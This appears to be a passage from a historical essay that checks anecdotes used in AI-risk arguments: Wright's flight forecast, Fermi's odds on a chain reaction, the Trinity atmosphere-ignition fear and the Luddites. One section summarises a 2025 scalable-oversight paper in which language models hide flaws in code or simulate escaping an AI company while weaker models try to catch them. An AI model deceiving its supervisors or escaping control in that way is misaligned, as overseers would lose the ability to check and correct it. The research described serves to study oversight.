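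Szilard's other patent from 1934 gives some idea of how selective the story is. It has the same title as the secret one, and Dannen says it includes a proposal for nuclear fusion, the joining of light nuclei, by heating a small space to an extreme temperature for a fraction of a second. Wellerstein doubts that Szilard understood it as fusion. If Dannen is right, Szilard had two ideas for nuclear energy at about the same time. The chain reaction, which is the one people tell the story of, led to a working reactor in under nine years, while no commercial power station runs on fusion more than ninety years later.

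Szilard's years of preparation have also served as a precedent. In 2014 Katja Grace interviewed Wellerstein for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, as part of a study of early efforts to avert predicted problems. *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* begins with Grace asking how a patent was supposed to help. Wellerstein writes on his blog that Szilard's early work was most valuable in 1939, when he did not have to catch up because he had already thought much of it through.

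Szilard's preparation did not let him control what other physicists published. In February 1939 he wrote to Joliot in Paris, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and America keep any results about neutrons from uranium private so that Germany would not learn of them. His colleagues at Columbia agreed to delay their papers, but Joliot's group published in *Nature* on 18 March, and Fermi then saw no point in holding back. Szilard wanted to keep waiting, reasoning that Joliot would have to agree if the Americans knew his results and he did not know theirs. The head of the physics department decided against Szilard, and both Columbia papers appeared on 15 April.

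## Wilbur Wright's fifty years and Fermi's ten per cent

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that there will be no clear sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, is near, so people shouldn't wait for one before working on its dangers. Part of its evidence is the remarks of two people who doubted a technology and then built it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, and Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was very unlikely.

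Neither remark has a known contemporary record. Wilbur described his own seven years later, and Leo Szilard described Fermi's about twenty-one years later.

### The essay's argument

The essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley filled a room with smoke while students answered a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students on their own responded 75 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent did when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but when it rings, everyone knows at once that leaving is acceptable. He expects the signs of AGI, like the smoke, to always be open to argument.

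Yudkowsky gives history as one of his reasons. He writes that very often, even for scientists at the centre of a field, "key technological developments still seem decades away, five years before they show up". He says that three years before Fermi sustained a fission chain reaction with uranium, Fermi "voiced 90% confidence that it was impossible". Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said a year later that net power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years off, but admits that he didn't keep the citation.

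Yudkowsky also says Rutherford dismissed energy from "atomic fission" in 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered fission. This error does little harm to Yudkowsky's argument that scientists judge the future by how hard their work is with today's tools.

### A bad season at Kitty Hawk

On 5 November 1908, Wilbur accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris. In the English wording on Aviation Quotations, he admitted that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers were flying two years later, and he said this "demonstration of my inability as a prophet" shocked him so much that he gave up making predictions. Yudkowsky reports the remark correctly.

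*Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur as writing that when the brothers left Kitty Hawk in 1901 they doubted they would ever resume their experiments, and that he predicted men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". He was 34 then and Orville had just turned 30, so this prediction means about the same as the fifty years. Orville later remembered a much stronger remark, "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" Time magazine prints the thousand years as a plain prediction from 1901. Yudkowsky's fifty years is the better number, since it comes from Wilbur himself.

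The brothers had good reason to be discouraged. Their new glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and its longest flight covered 389 feet. Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised them, said nobody had ever done better, but they considered the season a failure. When they got home, their sister Katharine wrote to their father that they "haven't had much to say about flying" and talked mostly about how disagreeable one of their companions, Edward Huffaker, had been. Her letter supports Wilbur's account of their mood but gives no number.

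The mood didn't last. Within a month Wilbur gave an optimistic talk to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). Chanute introduced him by remarking that the profession had until recently "fought shy" of the subject. The printed talk is a contemporary record, but the brothers cut Wilbur's harshest criticism of the published figures for air pressure on wings because Orville worried that the figures might be right after all. In October Wilbur was still correcting the summer's data, as he told Chanute in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1901). He complained that Huffaker left stopwatches and anemometers (wind gauges) uncovered on drifting sand, used a camera as a stool, and took readings that were always too favourable. This continued work suggests that Wilbur had not really written off flight for the next fifty years.

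That autumn the brothers tested more than two hundred wing shapes in a wind tunnel and found that the published figures were wrong. They finished before Christmas, so the obstacle behind Wilbur's "fifty years" was largely gone within about four months of the remark. In September and October 1902 they made more than a thousand flights in a glider designed from their own figures.

The remark is poor evidence about forecasting in general, since Wilbur made it to his brother at a low moment and soon behaved as if he didn't believe it. But it fits one part of Yudkowsky's argument very well. He thinks "fifty years" often means only that the speaker doesn't see how to do something, and in August 1901 Wilbur didn't see how people could fly.

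Wilbur's claim to have given up prediction was a joke. Earlier in 1908, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by his forecast that "an independent solution of the flying problem would require at least five years". On 16 January, in another letter to Chanute (1908), he predicted that within fifteen years governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines. Twelve days after the Paris speech, the London magazine *Motor* published his views on the aeroplane's next five years. Centennial of Flight's *Wright Brothers Bibliography* summarises them as a prediction of military use.

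He was right about government spending and war, but he underestimated how soon his rivals would succeed. Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in France in January 1908, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909. Blériot had watched Wilbur fly by then, so his success wasn't wholly independent. The Wrights were also trying to sell their machine, which gave them an interest in believing that they were far ahead. Even so, this forecast would serve Yudkowsky better than the fifty-year one, because Wilbur put it in writing and repeated it, and he knew more about flying than anyone alive.

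### What Fermi gave ten per cent

The exchange with Fermi took place in New York around the end of January 1939, soon after Szilard heard about fission. Szilard wanted to keep Germany from learning that a chain reaction in uranium might be possible. By then Fermi had also thought of a chain reaction and had discussed it at a private meeting in Washington.

According to Szilard, he asked Rabi to tell Fermi to keep quiet, and Rabi came back with Fermi's answer, "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would emit neutrons, "and then of course that a chain reaction can be made". Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He added that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him that chance of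 dying, he would get excited about it.

Fermi was estimating the probability of something nobody had measured. The physicist Edward Teller, in a recorded interview on Web of Stories, also recalled that at the very end of January nobody knew whether the additional neutrons existed. It isn't clear whether the ten per cent referred to the neutrons or to the chain reaction. Fermi's "of course" suggests that he treated them as one question, but uranium could emit neutrons and the chain could still die out if too many of them escaped or landed in atoms that didn't split.

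Yudkowsky's "90% confidence that it was impossible" comes from subtracting Fermi's ten per cent from a hundred, which is fair arithmetic if the ten per cent referred to the chain reaction. But Fermi didn't say it, and it makes him sound as though he had ruled the idea out, when he had raised it with colleagues himself and was setting up an experiment to test it. The distortion is mild, since Fermi did think the chain reaction unlikely and did build one within four years.

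The companion site for If Anyone Builds It changes more, adding "Fermi reconsidered" after Rabi's reply. Szilard did not recall this. He said that the line between them "was drawn" that day, because both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

The site also says that Fermi lost the argument over publishing, but he won it in April 1939, when the Columbia papers on neutrons came out. He lost a later one in 1940, over whether to publish a measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs. Szilard recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper" at the idea of secrecy, but the head of the department took Szilard's side.

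### From ten per cent to a reactor

Evidence that came quickly seems to have changed Fermi's mind. His first experiment didn't work well because his radioactive source emitted fast neutrons, which were hard to distinguish from any that the uranium might produce. Szilard and Zinn had succeeded on 3 March because their source emitted slow neutrons, so any fast ones had to come from the uranium. Fermi borrowed their source and saw the fast neutrons too.

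That spring Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water, which slows neutrons down and makes them more likely to split uranium. The uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and they concluded that water and uranium would sustain a chain reaction. Then the physicist George Placzek visited and showed them their mistake. Water absorbs neutrons too, so they would have to use less of it, but with less water the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting. In about five months, Fermi had gone from giving a chain reaction a ten per cent chance to believing in a design that couldn't work.

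In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite would work better than water. Fermi responded coolly, and the following winter he turned to cosmic rays while they waited for money to buy graphite. Szilard later found it incredible that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940 nobody in the United States did any experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium. When $6,000 arrived from the government, Fermi measured the graphite. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, his team's pile of graphite and uranium sustained a chain reaction.

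This record counts against the site's statement that Fermi remained a sceptic "almost until the moment" he oversaw the first pile. He was slow and hard to alarm, but he was working on the problem for much of that time. Anderson, who helped to build the pile, later wondered how it happened that Szilard invented the chain reaction and Fermi built it.

The site raises a better question, which is why Fermi said "Nuts!" at all. His defenders point out that the Earth hasn't exploded, so uranium can't be very easy to set off. The site answers that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't. Both points are right. A lump of ordinary uranium doesn't sustain a chain reaction, but ordinary uranium spaced out in enough pure graphite does. The defenders' argument therefore justifies doubt that a lump would work, but much less doubt that some other arrangement would.

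Yudkowsky's second claim, that in 1940 Fermi put net power fifty years away, is apocryphal on present evidence. Szilard's recollections of that year show that Fermi was unimpressed. When Szilard asked what he thought of a new paper by Frédéric Joliot, which Szilard read as showing that water had come very close to working, Fermi said, "Not much." But Szilard mentions no number of years, and he had little reason to leave out such a mistake. Yudkowsky did warn his readers that he was relying on memory. The figure is the same as Wilbur's, which may be a coincidence, but Yudkowsky could easily have mixed up the two stories.

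### What memory does to a good line

Szilard's account is the only source for the scene in Fermi's office. The editors explain that visitors sometimes interviewed him and that his wife taped a few of these interviews. They say they changed only what was needed to turn speech into written English, and a typed transcript of the tapes has the same exchange, including the pneumonia. So the editors didn't sharpen the story, but Szilard may have, since he was on one side of the quarrel, events had proved him right, and Fermi had died in 1954.

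The pianist Lili Kraus told the editors that every word of a different conversation on the tapes was true. They cite no witness for this conversation, though Rabi was alive when it appeared in print and could have objected. Szilard's letter to Joliot of 2 February 1939 confirms that he was pressing for secrecy at the time, but his summary of it mentions no odds. Most likely the disagreement was real and the wording approximate. Fermi could have said "small" and Szilard could have supplied the number, though ten per cent is an odd figure to invent, because a smaller one would make a better story.

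Wilbur's case is different because he was talking about himself. A man accepting a medal for flying loses nothing by admitting that he once thought flight was fifty years away, which weakens the usual reason for trusting a story that embarrasses the teller. The joke also works better with a round number.

Almost every change in the retellings makes the doubter look more wrong. Fifty years became a thousand, a ten per cent chance became ninety per cent confidence, and a few weeks of strong doubt became nearly four years. This can happen without anyone lying, because people enjoy repeating the version with the bigger contrast.

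### Whether builders know they are close

Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The average wait is twenty rolls, no matter how many they have already made, so a person who says "about twenty more" every time is reasoning correctly, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if a technology has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, the average wait is always fifty years, and the chance that it arrives within the next two is about 4 per cent. If Wilbur meant this, flight came unusually early by chance in 1903, and his reasoning may have been fine.

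Yudkowsky similarly says that a distant breakthrough and a close one feel the same to people at the time. But building a machine differs from rolling a die because each problem the builders solve changes the odds. The Wrights knew by October 1902 that their wings and controls worked, more than a year before they flew with an engine. Fermi knew from the spring of 1939 that a chain reaction was a serious prospect, more than three years before he achieved one. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this. He writes that three months before the pile worked, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was decades away, though Fermi's view had changed much earlier than that.

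The two stories support the claim that builders can be badly wrong two to four years ahead, while a central fact is still unmeasured, and can discover their mistake quite suddenly. This is narrower than the claim that builders may not know they are close. Outsiders can remain unaware until the end. Yudkowsky argues that this is because progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and most people, including most experts, know less. In the nuclear case, the secrecy that physicists imposed on themselves from 1940 also kept outsiders uninformed.

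Yudkowsky's essay has more direct evidence about AI researchers. In a survey led by Katja Grace, 352 of them estimated when machines would do all human work better and more cheaply. Those asked when all occupations could be automated gave a 50 per cent chance within 121 years, while those asked when machines could accomplish every task gave the same chance within 44 years. Part of the gap may be because the first group had already answered questions about particular occupations. But a forecast that moves by 77 years when the wording changes isn't based on much knowledge of how close the technology is, so the survey supports Yudkowsky better than either anecdote does.

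When Yudkowsky wrote, heads of AI laboratories were publishing articles that explained why AGI was decades away. Coxon and Hubinger also came from inside an AI laboratory, Anthropic, but their warnings in autumn 2026 were about the near future. Hubinger's 10 per cent chance of extinction implies at least a 10 per cent chance that a sufficiently powerful system will exist within about ten years. These builders do not place AGI fifty years away, so they do not fit the pattern that Yudkowsky took from Wright and Fermi.

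They could be where Fermi was in 1942, when he could see how to produce a chain reaction and most of the world couldn't. Or they could be where he was in June 1939, convinced by a good result and about to learn from Placzek that he was wrong about water. Yudkowsky's essay is right that an outsider can't easily tell which. The second case is less reassuring than it sounds, because Fermi's mistake delayed the chain reaction without preventing it.

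Rabi's argument holds even if the scene didn't happen as told, because an argument doesn't depend on who made it or when. Hubinger's figure also happens to be ten per cent. Someone who accepts it can still disagree about what to do, but can't reasonably treat it as too small to matter.

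## The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

Rabi's argument leaves open how small a chance of dying must be before people can reasonably accept it. A story about the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, seems to provide a number. Its scientists supposedly calculated a chance of about three in a million that the first test, code-named Trinity and held on 16 July 1945, would ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead because that was below their limit.

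Before the test, the scientists studied whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But nobody has produced a document from the time that gives a probability or a limit on acceptable risk. Both come from a magazine article published fourteen years later.

### Where three in a million came from

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, the physicist who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, for *The American Weekly*. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which she wrote, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". On this wording, three in a million was the limit, and Buck did not say what the calculated chance was.

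Compton had already told the story in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, which RealClearHistory's *Truman Unleashes Dawn of Atomic Age* (2017) summarises. In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, interrupted Compton's holiday in Michigan. His group had found that an atomic explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. Compton concluded that if this was possible, "these bombs must never be made". This rule is stricter than the one in Buck's article and contains no number. The memoir's line about preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to a chance of ending mankind appears almost word for word in Buck's article. She may have taken it from the book, or Compton may have been repeating a favourite line.

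Later accounts changed the number. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the journalist John Horgan gave the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of the original figure. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeated Horgan's number in a story about a paper co-written by Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT. That paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), puts Compton's figure at 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million, which is about 90 times the number in the Guardian.

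The physicist H. C. Dudley revived Buck's number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1975. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. According to Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe added that there were already many excellent reasons against nuclear war and no need to invent another.

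Compton had died in 1962 and could not settle the matter. Bethe was also relying on memory, and he had a reputation to defend. But the only full calculation made public supports him, because it does not produce a probability. On present evidence, the three-in-a-million figure is apocryphal. The story around it is distorted but not invented, since the fear and the calculations were real.

### What they did before the test

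Edward Teller raised the question in 1942. Light nuclei release energy when they fuse, but they repel each other, so they must be extremely hot to fuse. An atomic bomb would heat the air around it, and if nuclei in that air fused and released enough heat to make the next layer of air fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe dismissed the idea almost at once.

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Konopinski's work showed ignition to be "incredibly impossible" and put the question "really at rest". Konopinski and Teller reportedly wrote a report in 1943, but only references to it have surfaced, so nobody outside the project can judge how strong the argument was by July 1945.

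The public argument is in a later report, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller (Los Alamos report LA-602). It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, as Batzel notes in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975). It stayed secret until February 1973. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) wrongly places the report about six months before a test, apparently Trinity.

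In October 1945, three months after the Trinity test, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions had then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to make it look safe by comparison. Still, the letter is a contemporary record, and in it he conceded some doubt about a test he had supported.

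The worry became public before the US Navy's atomic tests of 1946, one of them under water. Time reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". In March Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" in the *Bulletin* and set out to answer it. That same month the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman objected that any argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that the scientists had been careless. The underwater test was on 25 July, three weeks before the date on LA-602.

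### How LA-602 works

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast a patch of hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. The burning can spread if the gain is faster, but it dies out if the losses are larger at every temperature. Where they lacked a measurement, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger.

To estimate the energy gained, they concentrated on collisions between two nitrogen nuclei, since oxygen is more stable and yields less energy. They assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic case any two that touched would react, whatever their speed. That gave each nucleus a target area of two barns, or 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Physicists had measured the target area for neutrons striking nitrogen, and its highest peaks were a sixteenth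 of that.

Physicists often express very high temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees. With 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei in each cubic centimetre of air, a nucleus would travel about 125 metres before reacting. At 10 MeV the nuclei approach each other at about 6 per cent of the speed of light, so travelling that distance takes roughly 6.7 microseconds. Two nuclei share the 17.7 MeV released by the reaction, so each gains about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

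The losses come from electrons, which take energy from fast nuclei and give off radiation when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the next layer.

The authors called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It was above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter. They put it at about 2.5 near 10 MeV, and in their summary they gave a low of about 1.6 just beyond that. They called this decline the one "disquieting feature" of their result.

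They then asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. The hot region would have to be about 57 metres in radius, or too much energy would leak out. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of material even if all the energy went into the air, and they thought at most 1 per cent would. The Trinity bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram. In a very large fireball, electrons would also lose extra energy by colliding with light before it escaped (a form of the Compton effect), which would quench the reaction within a few hundred metres.

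*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* leaves a "distant" chance that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. It also warns that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls for more work because its argument is complex and lacks "satisfactory experimental foundations".

A safety factor of 1.6 means that, to ignite the atmosphere, fusion would have to release energy 60 per cent faster than in a calculation that already exaggerated the rate. The authors did not estimate how likely they were to be that wrong, so the factor cannot be converted into a probability. Nuclear physicists did make large mistakes. In 1954 American designers overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the hydrogen bomb they tested at Bikini released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6.

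Later work removed the doubt about the atmosphere. By 1975 physicists had measured how nitrogen nuclei react with each other. Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, reported a simulation of a 375-megaton explosion that assumed nitrogen reacts much more readily than it really does. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. In a simulated sea with more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, the reactions added 0.006 per cent. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible". He also noted that stars contain nitrogen at high temperatures for billions of years, and nobody has seen it burn in the way Dudley feared.

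### Fermi's bet

The Economist's 2023 article on AI risk opens with the story of a bet. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in his 1962 memoir that Fermi annoyed him the evening before the test by offering to take bets from colleagues on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. This claim is separate from Buck's number and from the ten per cent chance that Fermi gave a chain reaction in 1939.

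Groves described Fermi's bet seventeen years later, but an account by James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, supports his. When the flash lasted longer than Conant expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility "jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier". So the story is probably accurate, as long as the teller makes clear that Fermi was joking. The bet isn't evidence of the odds Fermi believed in, since nobody who bet on the end of the world could have collected. Conant's moment of fear is more telling, because he knew that the physicists had looked into the question.

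### The "Compton constant"

Engels, Tegmark and colleagues propose estimating the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, which they call the *Compton constant*. They describe the story about Compton as "apocryphal", but in the next sentence they treat his estimate as real, saying that it led him to support the Trinity test.

Their paper studies how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. In each of four games, one language model tried to get away with something, such as hiding a flaw in a computer program, and another tried to catch it. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. They then modelled a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to work, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities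 of success. If three steps each succeed 80 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 51 per cent of the time.

With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first supervisor and the final system, the best chain of supervisors succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in a debating game and 9.4 per cent of the time in a simulated escape from an AI company. Tegmark told The Guardian that he had found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The paper contains no such estimate for real systems, though supervision failed about that often in the escape game. It also warns that the games are simplified, and that models told to act out an escape may behave differently from a system that is trying to escape.

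The paper also considers what happens if companies run the same risk repeatedly. If each occasion carries a chance *p* of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows how many occasions it takes for that chance to fall to a half. The paper attributes the range of 10 to 20 per cent to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

| Chance of losing control each time | Occasions until the chance of keeping it is a half |
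|---|---|
| 3 in a million (Buck's limit) | about 231,000 |
| 10 per cent | 6.6 |
| 20 per cent | 3.1 |
| 48.3 per cent (debating game) | 1.05 |

Tegmark wants each company to calculate its Compton constant because it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He expects that several companies agreeing on the figure would create the political will for global safety rules.

### If nobody calculated the odds

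Without Buck's number, three in a million, nobody can say that AI companies accept a risk more than 30,000 times greater than the one the bomb's builders allowed, or that the physicists knowingly risked the planet at those odds. The physicists who studied ignition concluded that it would not happen, while Amodei and Hubinger put the danger from their own technology at 10 per cent or more. That contrast is still striking, and it depends on documents and public statements instead of an interview about a conversation.

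The ignition story is therefore a poor example of scientists building something they thought might kill everyone. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, considers the bomb perhaps the only precedent for developers who fear superintelligence and build it anyway. That comparison works better for the danger of nuclear war, which the physicists continued to fear.

The story isn't a good example of a false alarm either. The earth's survival of the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 is weak evidence that the fear was foolish, because nobody would be telling the story if the atmosphere had burned. The good evidence comes from the physics calculations, which people did because they took the warning seriously.

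People who want a limit on AI risk can find one without relying on Compton. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. He accepts that the probabilities will be imprecise and contested, as they often are in risk management.

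The story also raises the question of who should set the limit. In Buck's account Compton, a physicist, set the limit himself, and Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised ignition with the civilian government. Germany's leaders did hear of a similar fear, according to the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". But Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942 for logistical reasons.

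Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and let others decide whether to accept it. By that standard Tegmark's proposal is half right, because companies could calculate the risk but should not choose the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably not welcome even the calculation, because they regard existential risk from AI as speculative and think the industry uses it to weaken established safety rules.

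The best defense of Tegmark is that his argument depends little on the number. Teller asked whether the bomb could destroy the world, and his colleagues worked on the answer before anyone exploded one. This account is well supported, and it is a good precedent for asking AI companies to do the same.

The physicists' example is hard for AI companies to follow. The physicists knew what kind of event they feared and could write down the energy it needed, and they could exaggerate every unknown and still get a reassuring answer. Nobody has an equation like that for an AI system that deceives its supervisors, so a company's percentage estimate of the risk would depend on judgements about how closely games resemble real life. A company could still follow the physicists' method by describing a particular way of losing control, assuming the worst wherever it lacks evidence, and showing whether its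 safeguards hold. It would do better than they did if it published the argument beforehand and let outsiders check it.

The precedent also covers only a case in which the result was reassuring. Compton wrote that the bombs must never be made if they could ignite the air or the sea, but his colleagues' calculations never forced him to act on that. Trinity therefore doesn't show whether a company that took Tegmark's advice and calculated a 10 per cent risk would stop.

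## The Luddites and the working horse in official and economic records

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery, mostly in 1811 and 1812. Unlike the physicists who checked whether their own bomb could ignite the air, the Luddites tried to stop machines that belonged to other people. Their name has become a word for anyone who resists technology.

Two versions of the Luddites' story circulate. In the older one, they were ignorant men who attacked progress. An early form appears in Hansard's record of a House of Lords debate, *HL Deb 27 February 1812 vol 21 cc964-79*, in which the Lord Chancellor blamed the riots on a "mistaken notion" that better machinery hurt the workers. In the newer version, they were skilled people with nothing against machines. The journalist Brian Merchant, in an essay excerpted at length in Lawyers, Guns and Money's *The Luddites*, writes that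 they "were not opposed to technology" but to the way employers used it against them. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* makes the same correction.

Randall (2006) shows in *'Engines of Mischief'*, using letters, newspapers and government files, that Luddism was a set of regional disputes under one name. All the regions were in a slump, at a time when Britain was at war with Napoleon, a trade quarrel had closed American ports to British ships, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 had been poor. But the machines differed by region, and the newer version of the story fits some regions much better than others.

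### Ned Ludd and his letters

On present evidence, Ned Ludd is apocryphal. He was supposedly an apprentice knitter near Leicester who took a hammer to his knitting frame. In Randall's version, he was told to "square his needles", which meant adjusting the mechanism, but he took the order literally and flattened it. Retellings often date this to 1779. Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, told NPR's *Get with the times* that the first known mention of Ludd is in the *Nottingham Review* in 1811.

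Some threats from the period really were issued in Ludd's name. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* transcribes a note of 23 December 1811 that threatens informers with death "by order of King Lud". Letters like this are contemporary records, but they are weak evidence about who wrote them. A fifteen-year-old employee, for example, wrote the threat signed "E. LUD" that a Gloucestershire clothier received in May 1812. It is safer to compare the letters with what the crowds broke.

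### Nottinghamshire: old frames and cheap stockings

The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire already worked on the stocking frame, a hand-driven knitting machine invented more than two hundred years earlier. Most rented their frames and worked for hosiers, merchants who paid by the piece, and they owed the rent even in weeks when they had no work.

Their main complaint was about falling pay. Investors from outside the trade had bought frames to rent out, which drew in more workers, and some hosiers had begun making stockings on wide frames. An ordinary frame knitted a stocking to shape, while a wide frame produced a flat sheet that workers cut up and sewed together. These "cut-ups" were cheap and of poor quality, and women and apprentices could make them with little training.

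Knitters had long used wide frames for pantaloons without dispute. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* reported that men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods were worthless and gave the trade a bad name. The knitters also believed that a charter from Charles II let them destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. Early in 1811 they removed the jack-wires from frames they objected to, which stopped the frames without ruining them. When a crowd broke into the house of a man named Hollingworth at Bulwell that November, it smashed his furniture and every wide frame but left the standard frames alone.

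Robert Baker, a Nottingham magistrate, described the same pattern in a letter of February 1812, reproduced in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* He wrote that up to a fifth of the knitters in many places had been out of work before the trouble started, and that some hosiers had used this to cut the prices they paid knitters. Resentment of those who "paid the under-price" had been "the leading feature" of the trouble ever since. Once, when a frame-breaker carried off some cloth, it was returned the next day.

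Hansard's *HC Deb 14 February 1812 vol 21 cc807-24* records a related complaint from John Smith, a Nottingham MP, that some masters paid in overpriced goods instead of money. By his account, a man who nominally earned twenty shillings a week probably got fifteen. This practice could therefore cut a knitter's pay by a quarter without any new machine.

Breaking frames worked for a time as a bargaining tactic. After the first attacks, hosiers who met in March 1811 recommended a return to the "old prices" for properly shaped work. The attacks stopped over the summer and resumed in the autumn, when trade worsened and the agreement broke down.

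Some evidence doesn't fit this picture. According to a reward poster from January 1812, masked men destroyed five frames in George Ball's workshop, all "working at the FULL PRICE", and Ball's workmen signed a statement to that effect. The hosier who offered most of the reward had reason to look blameless, but Baker admitted that nobody could find a motive for some of the attacks. Luddites broke some frames because women worked them. Modern corrections of the Luddite story rarely mention that the customs the knitters defended had limited the number of women and apprentices in the trade.

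Lord Byron, who had recently been in Nottinghamshire, was being sarcastic when he said in his first speech to the Lords that "in the blindness of their ignorance" the workmen had failed to rejoice at improvements so beneficial to mankind. The sentence supports the older version of the story only if it is quoted alone. In the next sentence, he mocked the idea that it was foolish to value the livelihood of the poor above "the enrichment of a few individuals". He also said that on one kind of frame a single man did the work of many, so he thought the machines themselves had put people out of work.

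The newer version is still broadly accurate for Nottinghamshire. Most of the violence there was about prices and quality, and the knitters were willing to keep using machines.

### Yorkshire and Lancashire: particular machines

The croppers of Yorkshire finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and then cutting it level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill mechanized the raising, and the shearing frame mechanized the cutting. Croppers had fought the gig mill for years by petition and lawsuit, but in 1809 Parliament repealed the old laws that protected them. Randall says that shearing frames "would entirely destroy their trade" and describes the conflict in Yorkshire as much more directly one of man versus machine.

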